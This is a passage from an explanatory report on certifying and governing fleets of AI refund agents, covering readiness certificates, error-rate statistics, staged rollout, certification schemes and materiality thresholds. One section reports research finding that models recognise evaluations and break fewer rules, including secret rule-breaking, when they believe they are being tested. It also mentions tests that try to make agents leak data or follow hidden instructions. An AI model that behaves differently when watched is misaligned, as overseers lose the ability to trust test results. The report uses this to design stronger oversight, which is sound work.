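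At the time, Australian law left notification to OpenAI's discretion. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that the government planned to introduce legislation in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The underlying recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The reporting deadline is still unclear, but companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That protection matters because a company that expects punishment for reporting has a reason to keep investigating instead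 of reporting.

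## Certifying that agents are ready

Reviewers and alarms help only once agents are running. Before the finance director allows more refund agents, somebody has to show that serious errors will be rare. The readiness certificate sets out that evidence and specifies which agents it covers.

### What the certificate contains

The certificate behind the approval for 50 agents might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
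|---|---|
| Configuration | One model release, version 14 of the instructions, three tools, one source of fraud scores |
| Scope | Up to 50 agents and 1,000 refunds an hour, domestic orders, $100 limit |
| Criteria | No serious error in 3,000 test refunds; a stop command that halts every agent within a minute |
| Results | No serious errors and 41 minor ones; all agents halted in 20 seconds |
| Not tested | Gift cards; the weeks after Christmas |
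| Tester | A team that reports to finance |
| Dates | Issued 1 September, expires 30 November |

A serious error here means a refund that goes to the wrong person, breaks an approval rule or exposes another customer's data.

If the certificate left out the configuration, engineers could change the model and keep the certificate. If it left out the scope, customer service could use it to justify deploying 200 agents. Without stated criteria, "passed" might mean that the agent handled ten easy requests. The dates matter even if nobody changes the agent, because fraudsters keep finding new tricks.

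Suppliers have little reason to list what they didn't test, but approvers need to know. If gift cards weren't tested, for example, approvers could keep them out of the approved scope until somebody tests the agent on them. The finance director can also refuse an agent that met every criterion, because the certificate describes the agent and not how much the retailer can afford to lose.

### Agents, management systems and controls

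Companies use the word "certified" for three different things:

| Subject | Question | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | Does this configuration handle refunds acceptably? | Test cases and checked live refunds | Whether anybody would notice a later failure |
| A management system | Does the company have sound procedures for its AI? | Policies and records | An agent that pays the wrong people |
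| A control, such as a stop command | Does it work in the time allowed? | Drills | Errors that never lead anybody to use it |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, describes it as covering policies, governance structures and management processes across the whole organisation. A retailer could hold this certificate and still write a bad refund instruction for an agent, as long as the right people reviewed it and filed the paperwork. The certificate is useful evidence that the retailer will keep its registry up to date, but weak evidence about any one agent. Some auditors, such as BSI, certify management systems and also offer audits for an agent scheme (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), so a buyer should check which certificate a supplier holds.

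Controls are easier to test than agents because the right result is obvious. For example, staff can send the stop command and time how long the payment system keeps accepting refunds. They should run this test both day and night, and at the scale they plan to deploy, since cancelling 200 keys may take longer than cancelling 50. Even 20 successful drills in a row are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a stop command that fails up to 14 percent of the time.

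### What a clean test can establish

That figure comes from the same calculation as the sample sizes in the reconstruction test, and the calculation applies to refunds too. Suppose testers give the agent 3,000 independent requests and find no serious error. For a serious error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives a simple approximation:

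Upper bound on the error rate = 3 / *n*

An agent with a higher error rate than this would have made at least one serious error in more than 95 percent of such tests. For 200 agents handling 96,000 refunds a day, the bound works out as follows:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a day it leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 960 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 96 |
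| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10 |
| 288,000 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 |

To lower the bound to one serious error a day, testers need as many clean trials as the fleet handles in three days. That is 72,000 trials for 50 agents and 288,000 for 200, so evidence that was enough for the smaller fleet won't be enough for the larger one.

The bound is a worst case, and the agent's actual error rate may be far lower. But a clean test is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that sends one refund in 10,000 to the wrong person would get through a test of 3,000 refunds without an error about 74 percent of the time, then make nearly ten such errors a day at full scale.

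Whether 96 errors a day is acceptable depends on what they cost. At $60 each, they cost $5,760 a day, while 200 agents save about $24,000 a day. The retailer might reasonably accept this error rate for misdirected refunds but not for exposed customer data, in which case it should set a separate criterion for each.

If testers find one serious error in 3,000 trials, the bound rises to about 152 a day. Once engineers fix the fault, the agent is a new configuration and its count should start again, even though they will want to keep the other 2,999 results.

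Checking 288,000 refunds by hand, at two minutes each, would take 9,600 hours, so software would have to do most of it. If the software detects only half of the serious errors, the true bound is twice as high.

### Why real refunds differ from test refunds

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Test writers usually break the first condition when they reuse cases to save time. Suppose they write 100 basic cases and use software to produce 30 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If all versions of a case pass or fail together, the retailer has only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 96 to 2,880 errors a day.

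A weaker link between versions still matters. Survey statisticians use this rough correction, where *m* is the number of versions and *r* is the correlation between them:

Effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 769, which leaves room for 374 errors a day.

Real refunds also go wrong in clusters when the same fault affects every agent at once. An average of one error a day could therefore mean no errors for a year and then several hundred in an hour. Testing refunds separately can't show how likely such a cluster is, however many are tested.

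Fraudsters make the problem worse by seeking out the cases an agent gets wrong. An agent might make one error in 100,000 with honest customers but accept the same fake delivery photograph every time. Once somebody discovers this, the error rate on ordinary requests hardly matters.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a fault that a test writer might not think of. They ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers for money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters, which a test suite full of English names would not have revealed.

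### Staged rollout

Tuan and Sanyal ran that agent in shadow mode, in which an agent works on real cases but its output has no effect. A staged rollout usually starts in this mode. The organisation then gives the agent a small share of live work and increases the share in steps.

Suppose the retailer wants to move its 50 agents to a new model and then expand to 200. It should make these changes separately so that, if errors rise, it can tell which change caused them.

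| Stage | What runs | Condition for moving on | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, 7 days | The new configuration receives copies of requests and proposes refunds that nobody pays | No serious error in 3,000 randomly chosen proposals | Stop sending copies |
| Small live share, 30 days | 2 of the 50 agents | No serious error in 3,000 checked refunds; no more disputes per refund than the other 48 agents | Return both agents to the old model |
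| Full present size, 10 days | 50 agents | The same check; drills show that staff can detect and stop an overnight fault within five hours | Return to the old model |
| First expansion, 10 days | 100 agents | The same check; detection and stopping within two and a half hours | Return to 50 agents |
| Second expansion | 200 agents | Continued sampling | Return to 100 agents |

The time limits come from finance's $1 million limit on a single failure. At a combined $200,000 an hour, 100 agents would reach it in five hours.

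Each stage supplies evidence that the previous one couldn't. Shadow running tests decisions on real requests, but it sends no refunds, so it can't show how customers react, and software has to imitate the payment system's replies. Running two agents live shows customers' reactions while limiting the possible loss. If the new model fails badly overnight, two agents can lose at most $32,000, compared with $800,000 for 50. Only the larger stages can test the strain on the payment system and on complaints staff.

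The first live stage is long because some customers take weeks to dispute a charge. The retailer can't rely on disputes alone, because a person who receives somebody else's refund may well not report it. Checking 3,000 refunds takes 100 hours and finds errors that customers don't report.

By staging the rollout, the retailer would give up about $966,000 compared with running 200 agents from the start, because it would spend 47 days at 50 agents and ten at 100. It could reduce this cost by adding agents on the old model, whose record it already knows, while testing the new one with two agents.

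A rollback plan can also fail. The supplier may withdraw the old model during the trial, or the team may have changed a database so that the old version can no longer read it. The retailer should therefore practise the rollback before the first live refund.

Organisations can issue a separate certificate for each stage. Accenture's *AI Governance* describes the consultancy's own agent certification, which has seven readiness levels, with pilot use at level four and production at level five. Such labels prevent anyone from presenting a successful pilot as approval for general use.

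### What should void a certificate

A certificate should stop applying when its date passes or when anyone changes what was tested. Tuan and Sanyal would enforce this with a digital signature that binds the certificate to the agent's code, its model version and the rules used to generate the tests, so that a change to any of these invalidates the certificate. The retailer's authorisation service could compare the running configuration with the certified one before issuing each token, so an altered agent would lose access even if nobody noticed the change.

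Applied literally, this rule would make the retailer repeat every test after correcting a comma. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also want a change in an agent's specifications or surroundings to invalidate its certificate, but they would allow a quicker renewal when the change is minor. The retailer could set its rules in advance:

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
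|---|---|
| New model version | Void; start again with shadow running |
| New tool or permission | Void; test the new tool together with the old ones |
| New data source, such as a different fraud score | Void; repeat the tests that depend on it |
| New refund rule in the instructions | Void; repeat the tests near the new limit |
| Reworded greeting | Still valid if a short automated test finds no change in decisions |
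| More agents than the certificate covers | Valid only up to the certified number |
| Serious error in live use | Suspended until investigators find the cause |

Changes by a provider are harder to catch. When a provider changes a model, its version or how it routes requests, *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of a security standard from the software-security organisation OWASP, calls for a new security evaluation before the agent continues high-risk work. It also calls for logs of which model the provider reports using, but this helps only if the provider reports the change.

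The retailer could therefore run the same 200 test refunds every morning. If a hidden change altered 2 percent of decisions, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one of the 200 came out differently. Agents sometimes give different answers to the same request even when nothing has changed, so the retailer would first have to measure how much the results normally vary.

Some companies already treat changes this way. Microsoft's *From AI to Agentic*, about Accenture's use of Microsoft's Copilot agents, lists a new model or a modification to an approved application among the criteria for a detailed review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* is less strict. It calls for independent audits at least once a year that cover material changes, so a change made just after one audit could go unaudited for almost a year.

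When a certificate becomes void, the agents should return to the last certified configuration if it still works. If it doesn't, the retailer could let them prepare refunds for staff to confirm, up to the number staff can handle, and stop the rest.

### Who certifies agents today

The most developed commercial scheme is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that it has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, explains that AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while an outside firm collects the audit evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the audit is annual.

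The tests include attempts to make an agent leak data, follow hidden instructions or misuse its tools. The auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that gained full accreditation in November. Before accrediting Sensiba, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company.

Several suppliers now hold the certificate. UiPath is the first enterprise automation platform to do so, and Fieldguide (2026) is the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. UiPath says its agents were tested on more than 2,000 scenarios, but not how many they failed. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the scheme's total at over 5,000 scenarios. Even if an agent passed 2,000 scenarios without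 a failure, its failure rate on similar scenarios could still be 0.15 percent, and attack scenarios are weak evidence of how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes.

A supplier's certificate may not cover what its customer runs. UiPath's tests covered a suite of products, but a retailer that connects one of them to its own payment system creates a new configuration. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

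Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that software can check. Its tests are based on an ontology, a structured description of an industry's rules, roles and terms. Software turns each rule into at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should catch a violation, and adds cases around numerical limits. For the retailer's rule on staff confirmation, the software might test refunds of $79, $80 and $81. An agent that passes 95 percent of its tests is approved, one that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs a person's permission, and the system blocks the rest.

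Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study used 125 legal requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare. Tests based on the ontology covered 48.3 percent of them, compared with 33.1 percent for tests built around invented types of user. The ontology's lead over two simpler methods was too small to be statistically reliable. When the researchers planted 25 faults in agents, the ontology tests caught 40 percent, fewer than any other method, although they did better with two other models. The proposed certificate requires tests that cover at least 95 percent of the rules, far more than the ontology tests covered. No agent in the pilot reached the 95 percent pass mark.

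These results are early, and the study has several conflicts of interest. Tuan founded the company whose platform it evaluates, one author wrote both the ontology and the checklist used to judge it, and the main experiment used the same AI model to write the tests and grade them. However, the paper reports the unfavourable results in full. A separate problem is that the pass mark counts all failures equally, so an agent could fail one test in 20, always by paying the wrong person, and still be approved.

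Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certifying how independently an agent works. At level one a person directs the agent, and at level five a person can only watch it and switch it off. The retailer's agents are close to level four, since staff approve refunds above $80 and the agents handle the rest. The developer would give an outside body the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent never acts above the claimed level. The outside body would run private tests and issue a certificate that other agents and developers can read.

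To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add human help each round until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, not how much supervision would make it safe.

| | AIUC-1 | Tuan and Sanyal | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | AIUC, with an outside auditor | Software, with a person for borderline results | A government body, charity or company |
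| Who pays | The company seeking the certificate | Not specified | Not specified |
| What the tests cover | Attacks, errors and company controls | Industry rules, calculations and attacks | How much the agent involves its user |
| When it ends | Annual audit, quarterly tests | At a maximum age, or after any change to code, model or test rules | After a change to the agent or its surroundings |
| Results so far | Certified suppliers; little on failure rates | One pilot; no agent reached the pass mark | None; a proposal |

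Neither proposed certificate includes the number of agents, and under AIUC-1 the supplier chooses the scope. The retailer would have to add its own limit on how many agents it uses.

### Failures that appear only over time

Short tests can miss problems that build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will finish a ten-step task without error 99 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37 percent of the time, assuming it never corrects itself. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to act on its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI found in 2026 that its tests had missed failures that later appeared in use.

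Agents can also fail when they work together, even if each passed on its own. Tuan and Sanyal point out that the usual engineering methods for combining certified parts assume that the same input always produces the same output, which isn't true of agents built on language models. If the refund agent relies on a fraud-scoring agent, the retailer should test the two together.

The retailer can partly avoid the problem by keeping tasks short. If each refund starts with a new agent that has no memory of earlier refunds, a test that lasts one refund closely resembles the real work. This doesn't help with a coding agent that works for days. Its certificate should limit runs to the longest that testers have observed.

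### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the model behaves better because it has noticed it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models distinguished the two better in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

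Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information. Training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the experiments showed that this belief made them break fewer rules, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that it had since become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

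Suppose a refund agent recognises 80 percent of its tests and breaks rules only when it thinks a case is real. Then only 600 of the 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it handles real cases, and the upper bound rises from 96 to 480 serious errors a day. The retailer wouldn't know, because it can't see which tests the agent recognised.

The best response is to make tests harder to distinguish from live work. Shadow running does this well because the requests are real and the agent sees its usual tools. The retailer can also plant test cases among live refunds and compare the results with laboratory results. If the agent follows the staff-approval rule in every laboratory test but breaks it in live work, the laboratory results are not evidence that it will follow that rule once deployed.

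For refund agents, this problem probably matters less than ordinary mistakes. An agent that can't tell a cracked kettle from a dirty one still can't when it suspects a test. The problem matters more for rules that an agent could follow but might choose to break, such as a ban on splitting a refund to avoid review.

### Certifiers who depend on their clients

Under AIUC-1, the supplier chooses which agent to have certified and which auditor to hire. Auditors compete for repeat business, so a strict one may lose clients to a more lenient one. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

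AIUC has further conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. According to Schellman, it also helps clients close gaps before testing them, though auditors cannot prepare a client they will audit, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS. One client, UiPath, contributed to the standard, and another, Fieldguide, sells a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits.

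AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a good argument if AIUC pays a large part of the claims itself. If other insurers carried the losses and AIUC earned a commission on each policy, it would gain from issuing more certificates and lose much less from a bad one.

Outside involvement is growing. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has partnered with AIUC on what they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership may bring stricter professional rules to the audits, but the AICPA is a business partner, not an independent body that can withdraw AIUC's right to certify.

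The retailer can avoid some of these conflicts in its own certificates. Finance should choose and pay the tester, because it bears the losses, and the fee should be the same whether the agent passes or fails. The tester should keep some cases secret from the engineers and report every failure, including those the engineers later fixed. When the retailer buys an agent, it should treat the supplier's certificate as a reason to begin shadow running, and ask for the failure counts from the latest quarterly test.

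## Materiality thresholds: which expansions need approval

The materiality threshold determines which changes to the retailer's refund agents need the finance director's approval. In a single month, engineers might reword a greeting, replace a broken agent, add 18 more and connect a new source of fraud scores. If the director had to approve every change, she would soon do so without reading them, but if staff sent her only the changes they thought worth mentioning, she would miss large ones.

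### Materiality in financial reporting

Accountants and courts have long used materiality to decide which errors and omissions matter. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. International accounting standards similarly treat information as material if omitting or misstating it could influence the decisions of investors and lenders.

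Many auditors start by checking whether an error exceeds 5 percent of profit. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted this as a first step but warned companies not to rely on it alone. For a company that earns $40 million a year, the threshold is $2 million. A $300,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee would fall far below that, but investors would want to know about it. A small error can also matter if it turns a loss into a profit.

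The finance director makes the decision at the gate, so a change is material if a reasonable person in her position would want to decide on it before it happens. A numerical threshold can sort most requests quickly, but some requests below it will also need her attention. Her task is harder than an accountant's in one respect, because she has to judge a loss that may never occur, while an accountant usually knows the size of the error.

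### A large refund and a large expansion

The retailer's thresholds for single refunds, $80 for staff confirmation and $100 for rejection, can't detect an expansion, because any number of agents could issue refunds below both.

However, changing one of these limits is also an expansion. If customer service raised the staff confirmation level for refunds from $80 to $100, staff would no longer confirm any refunds, because the payment system allows none above $100. With 20 agents, that would remove 480 checks a day. The change is a single number in a settings file, so a threshold based only on new agents would not cover it.

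### How Singapore rates the importance of AI

Bank supervisors mostly apply materiality to a system as a whole. In its draft guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) called for assessments based on impact, complexity and reliance, which a consultancy explains briefly in Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). The retailer's expansion would affect them differently:

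| Dimension | What it covers | Going from 20 refund agents to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Effects on customers, operations and compliance | Rises, because ten times as many customers depend on the agents |
| Complexity | Opaque models and problems with data | Stays the same, because the model and data do |
| Reliance | Use in critical decisions and customer outcomes | Rises, because staff could no longer take over if the agents stopped |

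The draft covered both inherent and residual materiality, according to Mondaq. Inherent materiality is the importance of the risk before controls reduce it. The retailer should use something close to the inherent figure to decide whether a change goes to the gate. Otherwise customer service could claim that its controls make the expansion safe and bypass the people who check those controls.

Under the draft, firms would use a system's materiality rating to decide how explainable it had to be, and would prepare contingency plans for high-risk uses, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. DBS, the largest local bank, already takes a similar approach, assessing its AI uses for materiality and extending accountability to senior management and the board, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*.

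The most important question for a gate is when a change is significant enough to require another round of validation. MAS's draft rules left firms to decide this for themselves, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*.

### What the industry objected to

ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia's financial markets, objected most strongly to using complexity to judge risk. It argued that a simple model that affects clients can be high-risk, while a complicated internal tool may be low-risk. The draft also classed every AI agent as complex, so complexity could not distinguish an agent that summarises meetings from one that sends money.

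ASIFMA is right about sorting. The table above gives another reason, which is that complexity doesn't change when the fleet grows tenfold. But complexity affects how long staff take to find a fault. If nobody can tell why the agents are paying the wrong customers, the retailer may hesitate to stop them or restart them too early. Complexity is therefore more useful for estimating how long a failure might last than as a separate score.

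The association also noted that the draft gave criteria for assessing materiality without defining it. It asked what "materially dependent" AI meant, but cautioned against definitions or thresholds that might undermine firms' own judgement. These requests are hard to satisfy together. A bank with many kinds of AI may reasonably prefer principles from its supervisor, but its engineers still need a rule they can apply consistently. A supervisor could meet both needs by requiring each firm to set its own numerical threshold and justify it.

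Two of ASIFMA's other proposals would be risky as gate rules. It wanted to let small pilots move into deployment before their evaluation was complete, but that move is often an agent's largest expansion. It also asked for a threshold below which outside suppliers would not have to give notice of new AI features, and suggested risks to people's fundamental rights as one possible trigger for notice. A supplier's update that misdirected $60 refunds would probably fall below that threshold. ASIFMA's members would have to do the extra work the guidelines require, so they have an interest in high thresholds, though the burden they describe is real.

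### The final guidelines

The regulator made some concessions in the final text, issued on 7 October 2026. Firms need not create a dedicated AI committee if their existing structures provide adequate oversight. The Straits Times reports that basic policies are enough where poor AI performance is unlikely to have a material adverse impact on the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. Examples include proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes.

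The newspaper gives two examples of factors in the final risk assessment: the potential consequences of poor performance and the autonomy that the firm gives the system. The first is close to the draft's "impact" factor. Autonomy overlaps with the draft's "reliance" factor but is a better measure for agents, because a firm can rely heavily on a system that only gives advice. The newspaper doesn't mention complexity, but this factor may well remain in the guidelines, since the newspaper doesn't give a full list.

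Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* places materiality assessment in the first phase, from October 2027. Controls over the AI life cycle follow a year later, and The Business Times lists change management among them. A bank might therefore rate its agents a year before it has a full procedure for deciding which changes require a new rating.

One small change can make a tool's rating outdated. A tool that proofreads emails needs only basic policies, but if an engineer also lets it send them, it becomes an agent that can make promises to customers.

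### The American guidance leaves agents out

Singapore's guidelines explicitly cover agents, as Digital Policy Alert notes. The American banking agencies took the opposite approach in April 2026, when they replaced their 2011 guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), applies to complex methods that use statistics, economics or finance to turn data into estimates.

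Under the guidance, banks should put more effort into more important models and tailor their work to their own model risk and to the size and complexity of their operations. The agencies expect the guidance to be most useful for models that support significant business lines, services and functions, and most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models.

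But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", along with simple arithmetic and fixed rules. If a bank ran the retailer's refund agents, the guidance would probably cover the statistical model that supplies the fraud scores, but not the agents or the $100 limit. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

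In April, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects views and imposes no duties. Until rules follow, an American bank that wants a threshold for expanding its agents has to write its own, much as the retailer does.

### Rules for changes to approved systems

Three other sets of rules deal directly with changes. The most numerical set covers the models European banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. Banks have a reason to adjust these models, because a lower risk estimate lets them hold less capital.

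EU Regulation No 529/2014 required a bank to get its supervisor's permission for a change to a risk model if the change cut the bank's risk-weighted exposures (loans and similar assets, adjusted for risk) by at least 1.5 percent overall, or by at least 15 percent within the part of the business that the model covered. If the cut within that part was smaller but still at least 5 percent, the bank had to notify the supervisor in advance. Some changes, including certain changes to the definition of a default, needed permission regardless of their effect on exposures.

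The retailer could copy the two percentages, since a change can be trivial for the whole company but large for one group of agents. Percentages alone would be a poor fit for a fast-growing fleet, though, because ten increases of 14 percent would each stay below a 15 percent threshold and together almost quadruple the number of agents. The retailer also needs a fixed dollar limit.

The EU AI Act sets a qualitative threshold. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Using the retailer's refund agent to screen job applicants would clearly alter its purpose. Running 200 refund agents instead of 20 would not, so a company that borrowed this test would still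 need a separate one for scale.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. Suppose a company makes software that finds fractures on X-rays and expects to retrain it for new scanners. With its application, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, explains how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may still require one.

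The retailer could use such a plan for routine growth. The finance director might approve 50 agents now and up to 100 later, in steps of ten, so that she makes one decision instead of six. Her approval would hold only if the model, tools and limits stay the same and the number of customer disputes per refund does not rise. The plan should also state what happens if a step fails its test, because otherwise the department may treat the remaining steps as approved.

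### Calculating the loss before halt

None of these rules gives the retailer a figure for money that agents could pay out by mistake. It can calculate one from numbers that are mostly in its registry:

Loss before halt = agents × actions per hour × value per action × hours to stop

Suppose an alarm now works day and night. The monitors take up to 40 minutes to notice a fault, and staff take up to 20 minutes to answer and stop the agents. With refunds at their average value of $60, the expansion raises the loss before halt from $24,000 to $240,000:

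20 × 20 × $60 × 1 = $24,000

200 × 20 × $60 × 1 = $240,000

The time to stop is measured from the first wrong refund, not from the alarm, until the last payment has gone out. It is the least certain of the four numbers and the easiest to underestimate. Without the overnight alarm, a fault could last eight hours, and the figures would be $192,000 and $1.92 million. The retailer should use the slowest time from recent drills, or the full eight hours if nobody has tested the alarm.

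The average refund works for estimating losses from a fault that sends ordinary refunds to the wrong people, but it is too low for a fraudster who can make every refund $100. The average can also hide a change in the refund limit. If the retailer raised the limit from $100 to $500, ordinary claims might keep the average near $60 for months, so the formula's result would barely change. Using the limit instead would show that the possible loss had risen fivefold. The retailer should calculate both and send the request to the gate if either result is too high.

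The formula also assumes that every refund is wrong from the start, which makes a fault easy to notice. A fault that misdirects only one refund in 100 might go unnoticed for a month. At 200 agents, it would affect 28,800 refunds:

96,000 refunds a day × 30 days × 1% × $60 = $1.728 million

That is about seven times the loss from an hour in which everything goes wrong. The approvers should ask for a second estimate, based on the smallest fault that the retailer's checks would miss and how long it would go undetected. Random checks on live refunds are the main way to shorten that time, because an alarm set for sudden changes may never go off.

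Another weakness is that losses can continue outside the refund agents. If another agent orders replacement goods whenever a refund goes out, stopping the refund agents won't cancel the orders. ASIFMA asked Singapore's regulator for guidance on how risks grow along a chain of agents. The retailer can at least use the dependencies in its registry to add the cost of those orders to the value of each refund.

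### Ten small additions

Suppose the retailer requires approval for any change that adds more than $25,000 to the loss before halt. A request for 180 more agents would add $216,000 and go to the finance director. But if customer service asks for 18 agents at a time, each request adds only $21,600:

18 × 20 × $60 × 1 = $21,600

Ten such requests would bring the fleet to 200 agents without any single request reaching the threshold. This can happen without any dishonesty. For example, a manager might add a few agents each month as the queues grow.

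Accountants have dealt with the same problem. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 (2006), the SEC gave the example of a company that overstated a liability by $20 a year for five years. The error changes the fifth year's profit by $20, but the balance sheet is wrong by $100. Some companies had measured only the effect on the current year's profit, which let errors build up. The SEC told them to measure both amounts and correct the accounts if either was material.

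The retailer can likewise keep the $25,000 limit for single changes and add a cumulative limit on all growth since the approvers last reviewed the fleet. For the ten additions, different cumulative limits would have these results:

| Cumulative limit | Additions that go to the approvers | Most growth without approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $216,000 |
| $100,000 | 5th and 10th | $86,400 |
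| $50,000 | 3rd, 6th and 9th | $43,200 |
| $25,000 | Every second one | $21,600 |

A limit of $50,000 seems a reasonable compromise here, because it requires only three reviews and never leaves more than 36 new agents unreviewed. When an addition reaches the limit, the approvers should consider the whole fleet, including the earlier additions, because looking only at the latest 18 agents would repeat the original mistake.

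The total also needs a suitable reset date. If it reset every quarter, customer service could add 36 agents each quarter and reach 200 in 15 months without any approval. It could also add 36 agents on the last day of March and 36 more on the first of April. A rolling 12-month period would prevent this but still allow 36 agents a year without approval. It is safest to reset the total only when a review of the whole fleet is complete. The end date on each approval then forces such a review even if the total stays low.

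It is also a mistake to add up the increases that departments report. If three departments separately double the number of agents, their speed and the refund limit, and the average refund doubles with the limit, each department calculates an increase of $24,000, just below the threshold. The three increases add up to $72,000, but the real increase is much larger:

40 × 40 × $120 × 1 = $192,000

$192,000 − $24,000 = $168,000

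Software should therefore recalculate the loss before halt from the live registry and compare it with the figure at the last full review. It should do this for everything that can send money through the payment system, whichever department owns the agent.

A reduction can offset an increase of the same kind. For example, removing 18 agents and later adding back 18 identical ones leaves the risk unchanged. But the retailer shouldn't use a lower refund limit to offset a new tool, because the tool may cause harm unrelated to refunds.

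The EU's 2014 regulation for bank models also barred banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. The ban helps against deliberate avoidance, but only if someone recognises that the smaller changes belong together. The running total doesn't depend on that, so it works even when the three departments have never spoken to one another.

### Harm without a dollar value

An agent that only reads customer records has a value per action of zero, so its loss before halt is also zero. The same is true of an agent that tells customers whether a recalled heater is safe to use. The retailer could invent a price for a leaked address or an injury, but people would argue about it and pick a figure that kept their request below the threshold.

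Yes-or-no triggers are better for such cases. The change goes to the gate if it lets agents do any of the following for the first time:

| Trigger | Example that needs approval | Similar change that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do something that staff cannot undo within a day | Delete customers' accounts | Suspend an account until staff look at it |
| Read a new kind of personal data, or send data to a new recipient | Read customers' private messages to sellers | Read the same order details in a new format |
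| Affect somebody's physical safety | Answer questions about recalled products | Forward those questions to trained staff |
| Widen their own powers | Create other agents, or change permissions | Ask a person for a permission |

The right-hand column limits what each trigger covers. Almost every refund involves personal data, so a trigger that read only "uses personal data" would send every change to the finance director. "Irreversible" also needs a time limit, because almost any mistake can eventually be corrected with enough effort or money.

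The number of agents still matters after the approvers have allowed a kind of access. If each agent reads 20 customers' records an hour and it takes an hour to stop them, 20 agents could expose 400 customers and 200 agents could expose 4,000. The retailer can set a threshold and a cumulative limit for customers exposed, as it can for money. But if a new tool lets an agent search the whole customer database, one action could expose every customer, so the number of agents hardly matters.

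A new model version also needs its own trigger, because it can change every agent's behaviour without changing any of the four numbers in the formula. A new version already voids the certificate, so the software that checks certificates can notify the approvers.

### Choosing the number

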